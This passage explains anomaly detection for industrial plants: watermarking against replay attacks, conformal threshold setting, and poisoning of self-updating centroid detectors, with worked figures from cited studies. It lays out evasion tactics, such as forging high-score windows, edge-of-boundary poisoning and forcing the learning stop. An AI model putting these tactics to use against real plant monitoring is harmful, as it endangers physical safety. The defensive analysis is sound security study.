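In the simplest case, each command affects only the next reading. If normal noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the watermark moves the readings by a standard deviation of m, replayed data give residuals with a variance of 1 + 2m². One m² comes from the old signal in the recording and the other from the new signal that is missing. With the threshold of 3.39 and one reading a minute, alarms during a replay become more frequent as the watermark gets stronger:

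| Watermark strength, m | Extra variance in the real readings | Average time to an alarm during a replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 day |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3 hours |
| 1 | 100% | 20 minutes |
| 2 | 400% | 4 minutes |

The second column shows the drawback of the watermark, which disturbs the plant even when nobody is attacking. Umsonst and colleagues warn that such methods can reduce control performance, which is partly why they randomise the detector's threshold instead.

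A defender can use a weaker watermark by checking for its correlation with the readings over a longer period. At m = 0.1, which adds only 1% to the variance, the missing correlation stands out by about three standard deviations after 1,000 readings, or nearly 17 hours.

Watermarking can expose attacks other than replay. In *Dynamic Watermarking*, Satchidanandan and Kumar (2017) consider an attacker who controls some sensors and knows everything except the secret signal. For linear plants with bell-curve noise, they prove that if the reported readings keep passing two statistical tests, the false changes that the attacker introduces from one step to the next must have zero average power in the long run.

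In a plant like the oven, where old errors fade, the reported temperature must then match the true one on average over time. In a tank, a false offset introduced once can remain. The theorem applies to an endless run of readings, so it doesn't guarantee that a ten-minute attack will cause an alarm. It doesn't protect against forced alarms either, because an attacker can deliberately send readings that fail the tests.

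### Controlling the false-alarm rate

Conformal detection sets an alarm threshold by ranking anomaly scores and works with any detector. Suppose a defender has the scores of 999 normal windows. A new window raises an alarm if its score is among the ten highest of the 1,000. If the new window is also normal and the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

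A very low false-alarm rate requires a lot of normal data. If a detector scores one window a minute, a rate of one false alarm a week means it raises an alarm only when the new score is the highest of 10,080, so it needs a week of normal scores for comparison.

The guarantee doesn't cover hidden anomalies. A detector that scores windows at random also has a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it catches only 1% of anomalous windows.

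An attacker can lower even a better detector's detection rate without changing its false-alarm rate. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) studies a detector that catches as many anomalies as possible within a fixed false-alarm rate. The attacker alters only abnormal data, weighing the chance of detection against a penalty for distorting the data. Without that penalty, the detection rate drops to zero. A detector that anticipates the attacker does better, but still worse than it would without an attack. The model leaves out attackers who alter normal data to cause false alarms.

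Readings from a plant are rarely exchangeable even without an attack, because the plant changes with the seasons, its workload and its age. Martinez Gil and colleagues address this by giving more weight to past forecast errors that resemble current ones. They prove that the false-alarm rate is at most

α + Σ wᵢ dᵢ / (W + 1),

where α is the rate the operator chose, wᵢ is the weight of past score i, and W is the sum of the weights. The distance dᵢ measures how much swapping the new score with past score i would change the joint distribution of the scores. It is 0 if the scores are exchangeable and at most 1.

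If an attacker pushes every new score above all the past ones, each dᵢ is close to 1. With α = 1% and weights that add up to 99, the bound then rises to 100%, so it no longer limits false alarms.

The researchers tested the method with three forecasting models on seven single-channel datasets. At the thresholds that gave the best F1-scores, its average calibration error was between 2.5 and 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.8 to 4.4 points for a conformal detector that didn't adapt. The tests used data that changed over time but didn't include an attacker.

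A detector that adapts to change can also stop reporting an ongoing fault. The researchers observe that their method detects the start of an anomalous stretch and then quickly adapts to it, which they present as a way to reduce alarms. Operators who miss the first alarms of a long fault may get few others.

An attacker could use this deliberately. In the example with 999 past scores, if the defender adds ten forged windows with very high scores to the record, the detector will no longer flag any fault that scores lower than they do. The forged windows would cause ten alarms as they arrived, so the attacker would need operators to dismiss those alarms. Leaving flagged windows out of the record prevents the attack, but also stops the detector from adapting to harmless changes.

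If the attacker can make only limited changes, a defender can restore the false-alarm guarantee by having the detector raise an alarm only when it can certify that no change within the attack budget would remove it. An attacker can then cause a false alarm only if the original window already scored above the conformal threshold, which happens at most 1% of the time. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler et al., 2022) combines conformal methods and randomized smoothing in a similar way for classifiers.

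The detector will then miss more of the weaker anomalies, and the guarantee again depends on a small perturbation. Controlling missed anomalies in the same way would require a sample of past anomalies that resemble future ones. Few plants have such a sample, and an attacker has a strong reason to try an attack unlike past ones.

### Detectors that keep learning

If a detector updates itself, an attacker can also hide an anomaly by changing what the detector considers normal. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculate how far such poisoning can move the centre of a simple detector, which is the average of n normal examples. The detector raises an alarm for anything more than a distance R from the centre and updates the centre with every example it accepts as normal.

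The attacker's best strategy is to send examples at the very edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the planned attack. If the detector has a fixed-size memory, each one moves the centre by R/n. If it remembers everything, each new example counts for less than the one before, and moving the centre by D × R takes at least n(e^D − 1) forged examples. With n = 1,000, the difference is large only for attacks far outside the normal region:

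| Shift needed | Forged examples, fixed-size memory | Forged examples, unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 R | 180 | at least 197 |
| 1 R | 1,000 | at least 1,718 |
| 5 R | 5,000 | at least 147,413 |

These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν of it, real normal examples keep pulling the centre back. The two forces balance at an average shift of

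ν / (1 − ν) × R,

however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the data, the attacker can move the centre by about 0.053 R on average, so an attack further outside the boundary than that should still raise an alarm.

This bound assumes that the detector accepts all the real normal examples. But as the centre moves, some of them fall outside the accepted region, where they cause false alarms and no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a stop. If the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit a, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning. The average shift is then at most

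(ν + a(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − a)) × R.

With ν = 5% and a = 0.5%, this is about 0.058 R, only slightly more than before.

A test of the theory used real web traffic and 20 types of attack. The attacks were between 0.058 R and 0.179 R outside the boundary, so an attacker would need to supply about 5% to 15% of the traffic to hide them. For one attack, the predicted minimum was 15.2%. In a simulation, poisoning failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. That much traffic could be expensive to generate on a busy website, but an attacker who controls a plant's only level gauge already supplies all the level readings.

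The stop protects against poisoning, but an attacker can trigger it by causing false alarms. Kloft and Laskov's analysis excludes attacks that use junk data to do this. In their experiments, the detector's normal false-alarm rate was 0.1% and the limit was 0.5%. At one window a minute, eight false alarms in a day would exceed that limit. One or two would occur without an attack, so the attacker would need to add only six or seven.

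Once learning stops, the detector's model of normal behaviour becomes outdated. A change of season or a new pump can then cause further false alarms, which may keep their rate above the limit after the attacker has left. Operators who restart learning anyway risk training the detector on poisoned data.
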